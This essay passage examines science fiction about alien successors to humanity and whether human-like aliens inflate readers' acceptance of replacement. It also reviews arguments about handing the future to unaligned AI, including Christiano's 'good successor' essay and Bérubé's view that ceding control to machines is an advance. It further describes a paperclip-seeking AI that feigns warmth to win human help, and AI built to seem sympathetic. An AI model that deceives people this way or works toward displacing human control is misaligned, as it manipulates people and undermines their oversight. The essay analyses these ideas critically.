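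Butler changes the point of view as the trilogy goes on. As SciFi Mind's *Octavia E. Butler’s Xenogenesis Trilogy* outlines, *Dawn* follows Lilith, *Adulthood Rites* follows a hybrid child growing up, and *Imago* shows events through the eyes of a maturing member of the new species. By the third book, the reader sees humans from the successor's side. HiLobrow's *Diamond Age 75 (17)* expresses horror at the situation in *Imago* but says that readers care enough about the characters to want everything to work out. It ends with the question of whether Earth's humans will become as accepting of the Oankali "as we are". The change of narrator may explain much of that acceptance. A reader can want Jodahs, the young ooloi who narrates *Imago*, to find a family without judging that its parents' species was right to absorb humanity.

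Kara.Reviews' *Review of Lilith's Brood* describes the opposite effect. The reviewer, a science fiction fan, had expected to welcome drastically different human futures, but found the trilogy one of the scariest books they had read in a long time and came away less sure of their own open-mindedness. For this reader at least, caring aliens weakened the acceptance intuition, perhaps because Butler describes in detail what merging with them would involve.

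### Intelligence without consciousness in *Blindsight*

In Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006), a small crew travels to the edge of the solar system to investigate an alien object that calls itself Rorschach. It speaks to them in fluent English, but the crew's linguist concludes that it is recombining speech it has overheard and understands none of it. The creatures inside, called scramblers, look a little like brittle stars, relatives of the starfish. One stays unseen by moving only while a person's eyes are jumping from one point to another. The scramblers repeatedly outwit the crew, though they are not conscious. Human speech, with its constant references to a self, wastes so much of their processing that they treat it as an attack.

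In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Peter Watts* (2020), Watts, a former marine biologist, says that he originally set out to find a new explanation of what consciousness is for. Each time he read or invented one, he concluded that a non-conscious system could do the same job. As his deadline approached, he gave up, then realised that his failure suggested a better ending, in which consciousness may serve no useful purpose. Being able to imagine such a system is weak evidence that one could exist, and weaker evidence that evolution would produce one. But the possibility raises a problem for anyone who expects a more capable successor to have a richer inner life, as Stapledon's successors do.

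Like Lem's flies, the scramblers offer no basis for the acceptance intuition, however much a reader admires their skill. They are more troubling than the flies because they can talk. Someone who had only exchanged messages with Rorschach could easily think a person was answering, and might warm to that person.

*Blindsight* has a second set of successors. Companies on Earth have used genetic engineering to bring back vampires, an extinct subspecies of human that preyed on other people and was evolving away from self-awareness. The narrator, Siri Keeton, spends years drifting home alone, and what he hears on the radio suggests that the vampires have taken over. He can't remember when he last heard music. He tries to tell himself that humans revived their own predators, so the takeover is "the righting of an ancient wrong" and not genocide, but this gives him little comfort. Readers have reason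 to discount even this half-hearted acceptance, since Watts told Science Fiction Book Club that Siri is "a surprisingly unreliable narrator" for someone who keeps insisting on his objectivity.

### Moral aliens in *Three Worlds Collide*

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate points about naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what moral claims are without appealing to anything outside the natural world. A human starship meets two alien species near an exploding star. The first, the Babyeaters, are crystalline creatures who may have a hundred children each and eat about 99 percent of them, when the children are old enough to talk and beg for their lives.

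In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, Yudkowsky gives this custom an evolutionary history. The Babyeaters' ancestors kept the whole tribe's young in shared pens and could not feed them all. Killing some let more of them survive to adulthood, so the tribe punished any parent who spared its own offspring. Honour and friendship later evolved from the same emotions. The Babyeaters' word for "good" means "to eat children", yet the adults love the children they eat. They fought their last war to kill everyone who rejected the scientific method, and have had no wars since they finished adopting it.

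The Babyeaters write science fiction too, and nearly all the aliens in it eat their young, because the writers didn't want "anything so alien that their readers couldn't empathize". In some of these stories, wise elder aliens explain that no species can become civilised in any other way. Yudkowsky's joke illustrates the inflation claim, because a Babyeater who admired the elders would be admiring its own species' values and would learn nothing about humans from them.

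The second species, the Superhappies, share thoughts through sex, have abolished pain among themselves and feel the suffering of others as their own. They are far more powerful than humans. They propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. To compensate the Babyeaters, the other two species would also start eating infants that are not yet conscious, and the Superhappies would take up art and humour to please the humans. When Akon, the human commander, objects that people have chosen to keep pain, the Superhappies' spokeswoman replies that this "matters less to our values than to yours".

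Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending" humanity submits, though many people kill themselves first, and Akon lives happily afterwards. In the "True Ending" one of Akon's officers knocks him out, and the crew blow up the sun of a human colony to cut the route to Earth. Most of the colony's fifteen billion people have no time to escape. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions to the story is that the Normal Ending is better, which Yudkowsky did not intend.

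Yudkowsky's readers disagreed even before the story was finished. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter that invites suggestions for an ending, one reader couldn't think of anything better than the Superhappies' offer. Another called the offer preposterously one-sided, arguing that jokes and art are worth nothing to people who have lost their identity in exchange. A third noticed that they agreed with Yudkowsky more after reading the story and took this as a sign of manipulation. In the comments on Watts's blog post *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, which admires the aliens' biology, one reader felt no sympathy for the Babyeaters' crystalline children. Another argued that any judgement of the Babyeaters has to consider the experience of the ninety-nine per cent of children who die.

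The Babyeaters have love, honour, loyalty and peace, much the same traits that make Stapledon's galactic society attractive. A reader can't tell from these feelings alone what a successor will do. The Superhappies sincerely wish humanity well, and this leads them to force changes on it that many people would rather die than accept. Yudkowsky built both species to make these points, so they are not evidence that real aliens would be like this. But they show that an author can keep most of the feelings readers admire and still make the future repugnant to those readers.

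### *Pluribus* and *Bugonia*

In Vince Gilligan's 2025 television series *Pluribus*, set on present-day Earth, an alien virus has joined everyone except about a dozen people in a single mind that shares all memories and feelings. This mind has ended every conflict and won't kill even for food. It looks after the few who are immune, including Carol, a bad-tempered novelist, but it is also trying to find out how to absorb them. In *What The Latest Invasion of Alien Dramas Says*, an essay written when the series had just come out, Gross quotes Carol's warning that everyone has seen this film and it doesn't end well, and wonders whether it might end really well.

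In Yorgos Lanthimos's film *Bugonia*, a poor man named Teddy kidnaps Michelle, a chief executive, because he believes she is an alien from Andromeda who has come to harm humanity. She is an alien, but, as Gross explains, her people had been trying to cure humans of an aggression that was driving them to destroy themselves and the planet. After her ordeal, she gives up on the cure, kills every human and leaves the Earth to the animals.

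The successors in *Pluribus* are made of human minds, so they keep human knowledge and kindness and lose only their separate selves. In *Bugonia* the Andromedan aliens don't want the planet. Approving of its ending means approving of a world without people, in which the animals have inherited nothing from humanity, and hardly requires admiring the aliens.

### The stories side by side

The table covers these works and the novels by Stapledon, Clarke and Lem. In several of Lem's books humans are not superseded, but readers still have to decide what to think of a mind or a swarm that might supersede them.

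| Work | How human the minds are | What human goods survive | Who consents | Who narrates | Apparent judgement on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The War of the Worlds* | Envious and acquisitive, without sympathy | Most, since the invasion fails | Nobody | A human survivor | A horror that humans have also inflicted on others |
| *Last and First Men* | Later humans with familiar values | The fact of past achievement, and perhaps some spores | Nobody chooses the end, though the Last Men accept it for a time | One of the Last Men | Tragic, but good to have lived |
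| *Star Maker* | Familiar loves and curiosity in strange bodies | Love and community, mostly on other worlds | Some worlds accept destruction, but nobody asks humanity | An Englishman who joins the cosmic mind | Worship mixed with horror |
| *Childhood's End* | Overlords very human, Overmind hardly at all | Perhaps humanity's achievements, on one man's word | Neither the children nor their parents | An outside narrator, with Jan reporting the end | Both fulfilment and loss |
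| *Solaris* | The ocean unreadable, its copy of Harey very human | All | Nobody invites the visitors | Kelvin | Withheld |
| *His Master's Voice* | Unknown | All | Does not arise | Hogarth | Withheld |
| *The Invincible* | Apparently mindless | All, once the humans leave | Nobody | An outside narrator, often close to Rohan | Leave the swarm alone |
| *Fiasco* | Unknown, except that they want no contact | All on Earth | The Quintans refuse | An outside narrator, among the crew | Against the humans |
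| *Golem XIV* | Fluent, but without a personality | Intelligence, if people follow Golem's advice | Listeners are free to refuse | Golem and invented experts | Ironic and unsettled |
| *Lilith's Brood* | Affectionate and curious, but overriding refusals | Families, memories and part of the human genome | Humans, under heavy pressure | An outside narrator, then Jodahs | Ambivalent |
| *Blindsight* | Scramblers not conscious, vampires barely so | Possibly none | Nobody | Siri Keeton, unreliably | Bleak |
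| *Three Worlds Collide* | Strong moral feelings with alien objects | In the Normal Ending, art, stories and love without pain | Akon, under threat, while others refuse | An outside narrator, mostly close to Akon | In favour of refusing, at great cost |
| *Pluribus* | Human minds joined together | Knowledge, memory and peace | Only the immune can still refuse | Scenes mostly follow Carol | Open in the first episodes |
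| *Bugonia* | Able to pass as a chief executive | None | Nobody | Scenes follow Teddy and Michelle | Grim, with much of the blame on humans |

Readers don't consistently approve more of successors who are more human. They have come to accept the Overmind, which is barely human, but recoil from the Babyeaters, who have recognisable consciences. Who tells the story may matter as much as how human the successors are. *Last and First Men*, *Star Maker* and *Imago* are told by someone who belongs to the successors or comes to belong to them, and all three invite some degree of acceptance. Wells's narrator and Siri Keeton are humans who have escaped the conquerors, and their accounts are much bleaker. Free consent is rare in all these stories, and the clearest exception is the worlds in *Star Maker* that die joyfully.

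### Bérubé and disgust with humans

The literary scholar Michael Bérubé openly defends acceptance. In *The Ex-Human* (2024), he reads science fiction for reasons to give up loyalty to the human species. The critic Naomi Jacobs had asked what in a vengeful and xenophobic humanity any rational being would wish to stay loyal to. Bérubé answers "nothing", and says that anyone who gives that answer is well on the way to becoming ex-human. Harlan-Gran's *Review of Michael Bérubé’s The Ex-Human* (2024) identifies this as his clearest definition of the term.

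Bérubé takes his point of view from Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* (2008). The violence of China's Cultural Revolution and the destruction of nature convince her that humanity is evil, and she invites aliens to intervene. Bérubé doesn't share her hopes, and calls it a fallacy to think that a more advanced society must be kinder. He still thinks that the best of the bad options open to her is an ex-human outlook, which involves no admiration for the aliens and neither seeks humanity's downfall nor insists on its survival.

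Bérubé's reading of *2001: A Space Odyssey* is more cheerful. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Ex-Human* (2024) summarises his argument that HAL, the ship's computer, is unemotional and free of prejudice, and so would have been better than the astronauts at making first contact with aliens. He describes handing over to machines like HAL as an advance rather than a surrender. He also argues that the humans in the *Matrix* and *Terminator* films should let the machines have their ruined worlds.

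Bérubé finds the most compelling ex-human vision in *Lilith's Brood*. In his paraphrase, Lilith has had enough of her murderous fellow humans and decides that whatever the Oankali are doing will be better. Publishers Weekly reports that he prefers merging with the Oankali to the "rape, gun violence, and murder" of the remaining human colonies. Harlan-Gran objects, citing a page of Bérubé's own book, that routine sexual violence makes the Oankali's world possible. If rape counts against the human colonies, then making Lilith pregnant without her consent must count against the Oankali. They may still be better, since they don't murder people, but by less than Bérubé suggests.

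Bérubé gives a plainer reason for his verdict in his epilogue, writing, "I've had to lower my standards." After the pandemic and the Trump presidency, he tells the Oankali that they are doing fine. This is misanthropy, a low opinion of human beings in general, and it is a rival explanation of the acceptance intuition. Someone who says the aliens would be better than us may only think badly of us, without thinking well of the aliens. Gross's essay has the same tone. He lists pollution, disease, war and social media as evidence that people are bad at running the Earth, and suggests letting the aliens have a turn.

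The inflation claim predicts that readers will grow less willing to accept a successor as its mind becomes less human. If readers accept successors out of disgust with humans, their acceptance should survive that change but fall when the author makes the humans more decent. Bérubé's own choices fit the second prediction fairly well. He would let an unemotional computer, the machines of *The Matrix* and the Oankali succeed us, though these have little in common except that they aren't human. He is even ready to accept the Crakers, the gentle people a scientist designs to replace humanity in Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* (2003), though Nola points out in *The Ex-Human*, a review of his book, that ending violence there might also mean losing art, laughter and intellectual curiosity. But the Oankali, whom Bérubé finds most compelling, are also the most affectionate of these successors, so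 his choice may partly reflect admiration for them.

Some people accept a smaller place for humanity without despising humans. Gross is fond of Becky Chambers's *The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet*, in which other species are older, smarter and more influential than humans. He finds this freeing because the heroine can be an ordinary person with her own problems instead of a champion of the Earth. Humans have never led the galaxy in this book, and nobody in it has to be ashamed of being human. But nothing replaces humans in it, so Gross's fondness for the book doesn't show that people would accept extinction without contempt for humanity.

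Disgust is no more reliable than sympathy as a guide to the future. Butler starts her trilogy after a nuclear war, and the *Matrix* and *Terminator* films take place in wastelands, so readers compare the aliens with a human record that the writers have selected. A story can make replacement look good by flattering the successor, showing humanity at its worst, or both. Human cruelty is also an odd reason to favor human extinction. People hate cruelty because of what it does to its victims, and most of the victims Ye Wenjie has seen are human. Michelle's solution in *Bugonia* kills all the human victims along with the people who hurt them.

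Bernard Williams would have rejected Jacobs's question, because it assumes that humanity has to earn loyalty by behaving well. Williams thought that being human is already a reason for special consideration. Bérubé's answer will persuade only those who think loyalty to a species depends on its merits, and even they would need to know that the successor's record is better.

### What fourteen stories can show

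These fourteen works are a small selection from the genre, chosen because they deal with replacement in interesting ways. A random sample would contain many more stories like *Independence Day*, where humans beat the invaders and the question of accepting replacement never arises. The table entries are also judgements, and another critic could fairly argue that *Lilith's Brood* is a horror story or that *Bugonia* has a happy ending.

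The stories also differ in too many ways for any comparison to isolate the cause of readers' reactions. The Oankali are conscious, affectionate and willing to let parts of humanity survive, and a hybrid narrator eventually speaks for them. The scramblers have none of these advantages. If readers prefer the Oankali, any of these differences could be the reason, and so could Butler's prose. Differences between readers must also be part of the explanation, because one reviewer of *Lilith's Brood* ended up rooting for the new species, while the same book frightened another out of welcoming such futures.

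## The argument that human-like aliens make replacement look better than it is

Besides whatever support it gets from comparing stories, the inflation claim rests on an argument, which anyone can check step by step. Much of the material for it comes from Yudkowsky's essays. It goes like this:

1. People understand another mind mostly by using their own as a model of it.
2. Authors therefore tend to give aliens minds that they and their readers can model in this way, which means largely human ones.
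3. When readers approve of such an alien as humanity's successor, they approve because of its human traits.
4. The minds that might really succeed humanity could lack those traits.
5. So the approval does not carry over to real successors, unless something other than the story shows that they would have the traits.

This conclusion removes a reason for approving of replacement, but it does not show that readers approve too strongly. That would also require real successors to be less likely to have human traits than readers suppose. The claim that approval comes from human traits is also too broad, because some readers accept Clarke's Overmind, which is not human-like. The argument works only against readers who approve of replacement because they like the aliens.

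### Empathic inference

People routinely predict what others will do, even though a human brain is far too complicated for anyone to predict by working out what each part will do. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people have similar brains and can use their own to imitate someone else's. To guess what an angry stranger will do, a person imagines having the stranger's anger and beliefs, without actually being angry or sharing the beliefs, and notices what he then feels inclined to do. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference. He thinks it evolved because the only minds our ancestors needed to understand in detail were human ones.

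People can use empathic inference to understand someone with a different mood, opinion or personality, but not to understand an emotion that humans don't have. Yudkowsky compares this to vision. A person told about an alien from a universe with four dimensions of space can't rearrange his visual cortex to see as the alien does. Yudkowsky also imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching the Marx Brothers and wondering why anyone would seek that out. He tells readers not to pity the alien, because they have never "antled", apparently his invented word for a pleasure unknown to humans.

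This is informal psychology, and people have other ways to predict things. The statistician in Lem's *The Investigation* predicts the movements of corpses from regularities alone. But regularities help people predict what something will do and tell them very little about what it is like to be that thing, which is a large part of what readers respond to in a fictional alien. Empathic inference can also fail between humans. An autistic woman who commented on Yudkowsky's essay recalled that, when she was growing up, people often thought she didn't care about things she cared about deeply, because she didn't show her feelings in the usual ways. If small differences between human brains can cause such mistakes, the larger differences between humans and aliens should cause worse ones.

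### Humans in funny suits

Science fiction fans call an alien with a human mind a "human in a funny suit". Yudkowsky says that even an angular creature of pure crystal qualifies if it thinks like a person, especially an English-speaking person of recent decades. When he watched Hitchcock's *Psycho* (1960), he found its American characters more alien than most television aliens.

He thinks authors project themselves onto aliens without noticing. Illustrators used to draw monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, and he doubts that any of them had considered what a monster would find attractive. The illustrators found the women attractive and took attractiveness to be a property of the women themselves. An author who gives a cosmic mind love and curiosity may be making the same mistake if he just assumes that any advanced mind would have them. Stapledon may have made this mistake too, since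 his narrator finds spiritual kinship among the most alien beings in the cosmos.

Other authors make their aliens human-like on purpose. One of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested that writers who know they can't invent real aliens may sensibly settle for "hypothetical humans", who differ from people in one or two respects that the writer wants to explore. That choice isn't an error, but readers would be wrong to treat the resulting characters as a sample of what might be out there. Yudkowsky believes that authors can do better, and he recommends Jack Vance's books and *The Mote in God's Eye* by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. He gives no credit for aliens who become incomprehensible whenever the plot requires it.

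In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky distinguishes empathy, or predicting another mind, from sympathy, or being glad when it is glad and hurt when it is hurt. The two are closely connected in humans, so a reader who has used his own mind to imitate Karellen's grief is already close to grieving with him. This helps explain how trying to understand aliens in this way can lead readers to approve of them.

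A mind built differently might have no such connection. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only paperclips but still needs people's help to get them. It would predict people as accurately as it could, and it might smile at them to get that help. He suggests that readers imagine how it would see a human being by picturing themselves as a woodsaw with levers, some of which produce coins while others might fire a bullet. Readers' sympathy for an alien is no evidence that it would feel for them, though they easily assume it would.

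### Treating fiction as evidence of what is likely

Yudkowsky's warning against treating fiction as evidence would apply even if an author invented a thoroughly inhuman alien. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He says they use these stories, which they don't believe, as if they were historical cases from another planet, and ask whether the same thing will happen here.

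He objects that stories contain no probabilities. He illustrates this with a deliberately unreadable scene in which the hero enters an alien ship with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes or admit that he doesn't know, but a novelist has to choose one weapon and one kind of alien. Clarke may have thought his Overmind very unlikely, but he could not have conveyed that to readers within *Childhood's End*.

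Yudkowsky puts part of this in terms of information, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. He supposes that picking out a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* takes a hundred bits, so someone who begins by asking whether it will come true has skipped about ninety-eight of them. A reader who asks whether joining the Overmind would be so bad has likewise singled out one successor from an enormous number because Clarke wrote a memorable book about it.

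The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky quotes, noted another distortion. Films seldom show humanity dying out suddenly with no other civilisation to replace it, because that would be dull to watch, though it may be much more likely than a successful defence against invading monsters. The intuition that replacement is acceptable depends on some other mind carrying on after us. People who learned about the end of humanity from fiction have nearly always seen a successor arrive, and may come to expect one.

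Yudkowsky admits making this mistake. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited a traveller in a Vernor Vinge novel who has such a link and doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist.

The warning applies equally to frightening stories. Viewers who have seen the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*, may assume that anyone with a brain implant would be cold too, and Yudkowsky calls this a stereotype based on no evidence. Wells's Martians are equally poor evidence that successors would be bad. Yudkowsky goes too far, though, when he says that borrowing other people's imaginations stops readers from using their own. A reader who knows only Karellen will probably consider more possibilities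 after reading Lem's *Solaris*, even though neither book is evidence of how likely any of them is.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the mistake. Suppose a reader would rate a future run by successors with the traits he values, such as love and curiosity, at 0.8 out of 1, and one run by successors without them at 0.1. His approval of being replaced by unknown successors is the average of the two ratings, weighted by how likely he thinks each kind of successor is.

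| Chance that the successors have the traits | Calculation | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.1) | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.1) | 0.24 |

If the true chance that the aliens are lovable is 0.2 and the reader, after many novels about lovable aliens, assumes 0.9, he approves of replacement about three times as strongly as he should. Both rows use the same two ratings, so the whole error comes from the probability. He isn't wrong to admire loving and curious aliens, and if he tried to correct himself by admiring them less, his probability would still be wrong and his rating would be wrong too.

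The inflation equals the difference between the two ratings multiplied by the error in the probability, here 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. It is therefore zero if the reader has the probability right, or if the traits make no difference to how good the future is. Someone who would rate successors without the traits at 0.7 instead of 0.1 would get 0.79 from the optimistic estimate and 0.72 from the pessimistic one, so the mistake of imagining human-like aliens would barely change his result.

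Readers usually judge the successor in the story, who certainly has the traits because the author said so, and then apply that judgement to successors in general without a figure like 0.9 in mind. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky answers an imagined opponent who reasons this way. The opponent can "easily imagine" a galactic civilisation of agents nothing like humans who find great value in their own goals, and is happy to let the future go its own way. Yudkowsky replies that this civilisation is what the future looks like if things go right. The opponent has given it conscious beings who enjoy varied experiences, make discoveries and choose freely, overlooking how much of this comes from human values, and never pictures a future bad enough to alarm him.

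*Value is Fragile* also gives a reason to lower the probability. Yudkowsky thinks a future missing just one important value could lose nearly all its worth. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay its single best experience forever. Another might fill itself with the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. If a good future needs five such traits, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of being present, the chance of getting all five is only about 0.59, and the reader's approval falls from 0.73 to 0.51. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since the traits may tend to occur together and a future with four of them may still be worth a good deal, but someone who judges each trait likely can easily forget to multiply the probabilities.

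### Christiano's good successor

Replacement by other minds also has supporters outside fiction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes growing momentum in recent years behind the idea of letting AI systems succeed humanity. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AI systems, meaning ones that would pursue aims of their own, it would be reasonable to hand the universe to. He asked only about these because an aligned AI, as he uses the term, tries to do what its operators want, so people who hand it power keep control through it and give nothing up.

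He calls such a system a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI. If the future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, and a good successor must be worth more than that. If extinction would leave the galaxies free for some other worthwhile civilisation, it is worth more than 0 and the standard is higher still. Even the successors rated at 0.8 in the worked example would fail, so a reader can like a successor very much and still have good reason to take the gamble.

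Christiano was unsure how many systems would pass. When he wrote the essay, he guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one. He added that more thought might move this figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

Christiano was especially worried that people would confuse being a moral patient with being morally desirable. The commentary *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* calls a system morally desirable if people would be glad to see its preferences satisfied. Christiano feared that compassionate people who argue for the welfare of AI systems would unintentionally also argue for being happy with whatever those systems choose to do. He thought a successor's preferences matter far more in the long run than its experiences, presumably because its preferences determine what happens to everything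 else. A commenter answered that there may be no single successor in charge. If many competing creatures with muddled aims share the future, how their lives feel could matter more than what any of them wants.

Distinguishing the two properties doesn't make it easy to act well on both. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that merit moral concern, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity.

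### Children and corporations

Christiano suspects that many people feel warmly towards AI successors because they compare them to children. They picture humanity's automated offspring spreading through the universe and making some strange equivalent of art. He says it is just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit, or some garbled remnant of profit. PepsiCo's success might be morally valuable, but that is far from obvious.

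Christiano doesn't think AI is much like either children or corporations, and *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* lists some of the differences. Children share their parents' biology, which gives them a head start in sharing their values. Corporations have no experiences of their own, while an AI might, and they operate under laws that a state can enforce. But Christiano's point is that the first comparison to come to mind can decide how people feel about the future, and this doesn't require corporations to be a good model of AI. The corporate comparison is also relevant to fictional group minds. Nearly everyone who works at PepsiCo loves somebody, but this has little effect on what the company maximises, so even a group mind made entirely of affectionate people could have aims that none of them would choose.

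Christiano expects that people will be able to make AI systems sympathetic on purpose, as novelists do with aliens. He imagines a PepsiCo-like AI that is much better than humans at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubts it looks like a "moral monster". If people sympathise with whatever looks sympathetic, they lose the ability to steer towards systems that deserve sympathy. Some evidence suggests that appearances do sway people. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), Ladak and colleagues found in an experiment with 1,163 people that emotional expression and helpful behaviour were among the features that increased moral consideration for an AI. *Alignment Is Not Enough* treats this finding as support for basing moral standing on relationships and behaviour instead of verified consciousness. That might be a reasonable way to decide whom to treat kindly, but it would be a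 poor way to choose a successor, since a system could learn the behaviour without having aims that anyone would welcome.

Christiano acknowledges the opposite danger, that people will be cruel to minds that do deserve sympathy, as they often have been to other creatures. To address both dangers, he recommends investigating what the systems are like and being compassionate while the answer is uncertain.

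### The golden rule applied to aliens

Christiano also argues against people who think that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He finds the golden rule compelling even when nobody can return the favor. He wants to help people in extreme poverty largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons he is uneasy when one country cheats another.

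An unaligned AI might be in a similar position to those aliens. Humans can prevent it from existing because they happened to get here first. Christiano thinks a "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand over control if preventing it meant a serious risk of extinction, or of an AI that nobody would be happy with. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as humanity, so that chance alone had decided which of them was in charge. He admits that the two almost certainly come from different ranges.

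Christiano then describes a plan that he calls "completely insane". People would simulate the evolution of life until a civilisation slightly less mature than their own appeared, then show its members the real world and hand over control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to risk extinction. But selfish civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their old one. So the simulators would first test whether the simulated people were nice, meaning that they would also hand over control in the same situation rather than risk extinction. Christiano adds that humans can't be sure they are not inside such a test themselves, which gives them a selfish reason to behave well.

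Christiano's plan is wildly impractical, as he says, but it gives a reason to accept successors that does not depend on finding them lovable. The reason would apply to creatures with no humour, no music and no recognisable grief, if they would do the same for others. This makes the golden rule much less vulnerable to the inflation argument than a reader's affection for Karellen is. Christiano's judges also run the simulation many times and watch what the aliens do, while a reader of Clarke has one account of what the aliens said and must imagine the rest. A commenter objected that predicting an alien society might be about as hard as aligning an AI, since people understand so little about how aliens would evolve or organise themselves. The aliens might also find out that they were in a test and pretend to be nice.

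Even so, Christiano recommends building an aligned AI if possible, because people who keep control can still decide to give it away later, and that decision can't be undone. He regards a good unaligned successor as a backup plan in case alignment turns out to be too difficult.

### Whether human likeness is what makes a future good

A reader who likes Stapledon's galactic society could accept this whole account of how he came to like it and still see nothing wrong. He could reply that he approves because its members love and wonder, that love and wonder are what make a future worth having, and that it would be odd to approve for any other reason.

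Yudkowsky would agree with almost all of this reply. It justifies the reader's high rating of successors who have the traits, but it also commits the reader to a low rating of successors who lack them. Because the two ratings are then far apart, a mistake about the probability that successors will have the traits does the most damage. The reply defends Stapledon's galaxy well, but it does not support replacement by an unknown mind.

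Those who think human likeness matters less have a better case against the inflation claim. Barnett points out that a person's wish for a luxury watch seems no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, yet satisfying either could be good for the one who has the wish. If so, a civilisation with dull goals could still contain a great deal of value. But Christiano expects that if people would be glad of the successor's success only because it happened to create some pleasant experiences, there would be few of them, because nobody would be trying to create them. Even Barnett's view requires someone whose life can go well, and the scramblers in *Blindsight* show that a reader can't assume there is one.

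Nate Soares, another AI researcher, separates the human traits that matter from those that don't in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate and doesn't mind if future minds don't. He would call it a win if the future were full of alien minds having fun in ways he could hardly understand. But he also wants others to get what they enjoy, however odd, and he argues that this wish is also a human value, which successors might not share. Critics who accuse him of favouring humans therefore often want the same future as he does, but disagree with him about whether it will arrive without anyone working for it.

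In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano thinks that Soares hasn't properly answered people who are willing to hand over to AI. As he summarises their view, the paperclip example persuades only because it assumes that the successors would make the universe sterile and dull. This complaint is fair, because a person who imagines endless paperclips assumes that the successors will certainly lack the valued traits, with no more evidence than the novel reader had for assuming that they would certainly have them.

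A dispute among Yudkowsky's readers about octopuses shows how people confuse the two questions. One reader imagined a switch that would decide whether, after human extinction, intelligent octopuses with values somewhat like ours built a civilisation or nothing did. He would give something up to ensure that the octopuses did. Another replied that an octopus with art, music and science was only a human in a funny suit. That may be a good reason to doubt that such octopuses would ever evolve, but it is no reason to think their civilisation would be worthless if they did.

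### Concern for aliens with different values

Readers can also care about aliens whose values they reject. In *Three Worlds Collide*, the human crew want to save the Babyeaters' children, and many readers want this too. If people could value only minds that shared their morals, they would not care about these children. The reply is correct but limited. It counts against any version of the inflation claim in which readers care about aliens only because they mistake them for fellow humans.

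But the difference in values is easier to overcome here than it looks, because empathic inference works well for feelings like the children's fear. The story shows that concern can survive a moral disagreement when the suffering is familiar. It is much weaker evidence that people could recognise, let alone care about, what is good for a creature whose feelings had no human counterpart.

Caring about an alien mind also does not make it care in return. Soares observes that people may think fondly of an ant queen and wish her well, but that this does nothing to make her think fondly of them. A reader who comes to care about a very strange mind learns how far his own sympathy extends, but if that mind is to inherit the universe, he also needs to know how much it cares about others.

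Caring about a creature is also different from wanting the future to belong to it. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* loathes factory farming and would spend much of his money to end it. He wishes chickens well, but a future without them would not trouble him. Concern for the Babyeaters is even a reason to keep them from inheriting anything, because their children need someone to stop the parents from eating them.

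## What an imagined alien can and cannot establish about value

Yudkowsky's point that stories contain no probabilities applies to using them to predict what will happen. People also use stories to find out what they value. A reader who wants to save the Babyeaters' children learns something about his own concern for others, even though Babyeaters don't exist. Philosophers use thought experiments in the same way, to test a principle or draw out a judgement. These are usually a few sentences long, while a novelist's story may fill three volumes, and philosophers disagree about whether the extra length helps.

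### Details in novels and in philosophers' examples

The philosopher Greg Currie thinks the detail in fiction does harm. *Learning from Science Fiction* (Kind, 2022) explains his objection with the case of Mary, a scientist who studies colour but has lived only in a black-and-white room. Philosophers ask whether she learns anything when she first sees a ripe tomato. Readers don't need to know what Mary looks like or dreams about to consider that question, and describing these things would make it harder for them to tell what they were reacting to. Even a very plain novel contains far more detail of this kind than the thought experiment does.

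Kind replies that short examples have distracting details too. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, someone is attached to an unconscious violinist who needs the connection to stay alive, and a reader with bad memories of violin lessons may be quicker to unplug him. Philosophers think they can allow for such reactions, and Kind sees no reason why readers of fiction can't do the same. She also thinks some questions need the details. Rocky, an alien in Andy Weir's novel *Project Hail Mary*, belongs to a species without eyes that finds its way by sound and vibration. Weir works out how such a species might do science and reach space, and Kind is fairly sure she would have understood much less from a summary.

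Her example shows that details help readers understand a strange society, but understanding a society is different from judging whether it is good. Rocky is also a brave and loyal friend to the human hero. His friendship probably does more than anything else to make readers glad that his species exists, although they learn nothing from it about life without eyes.

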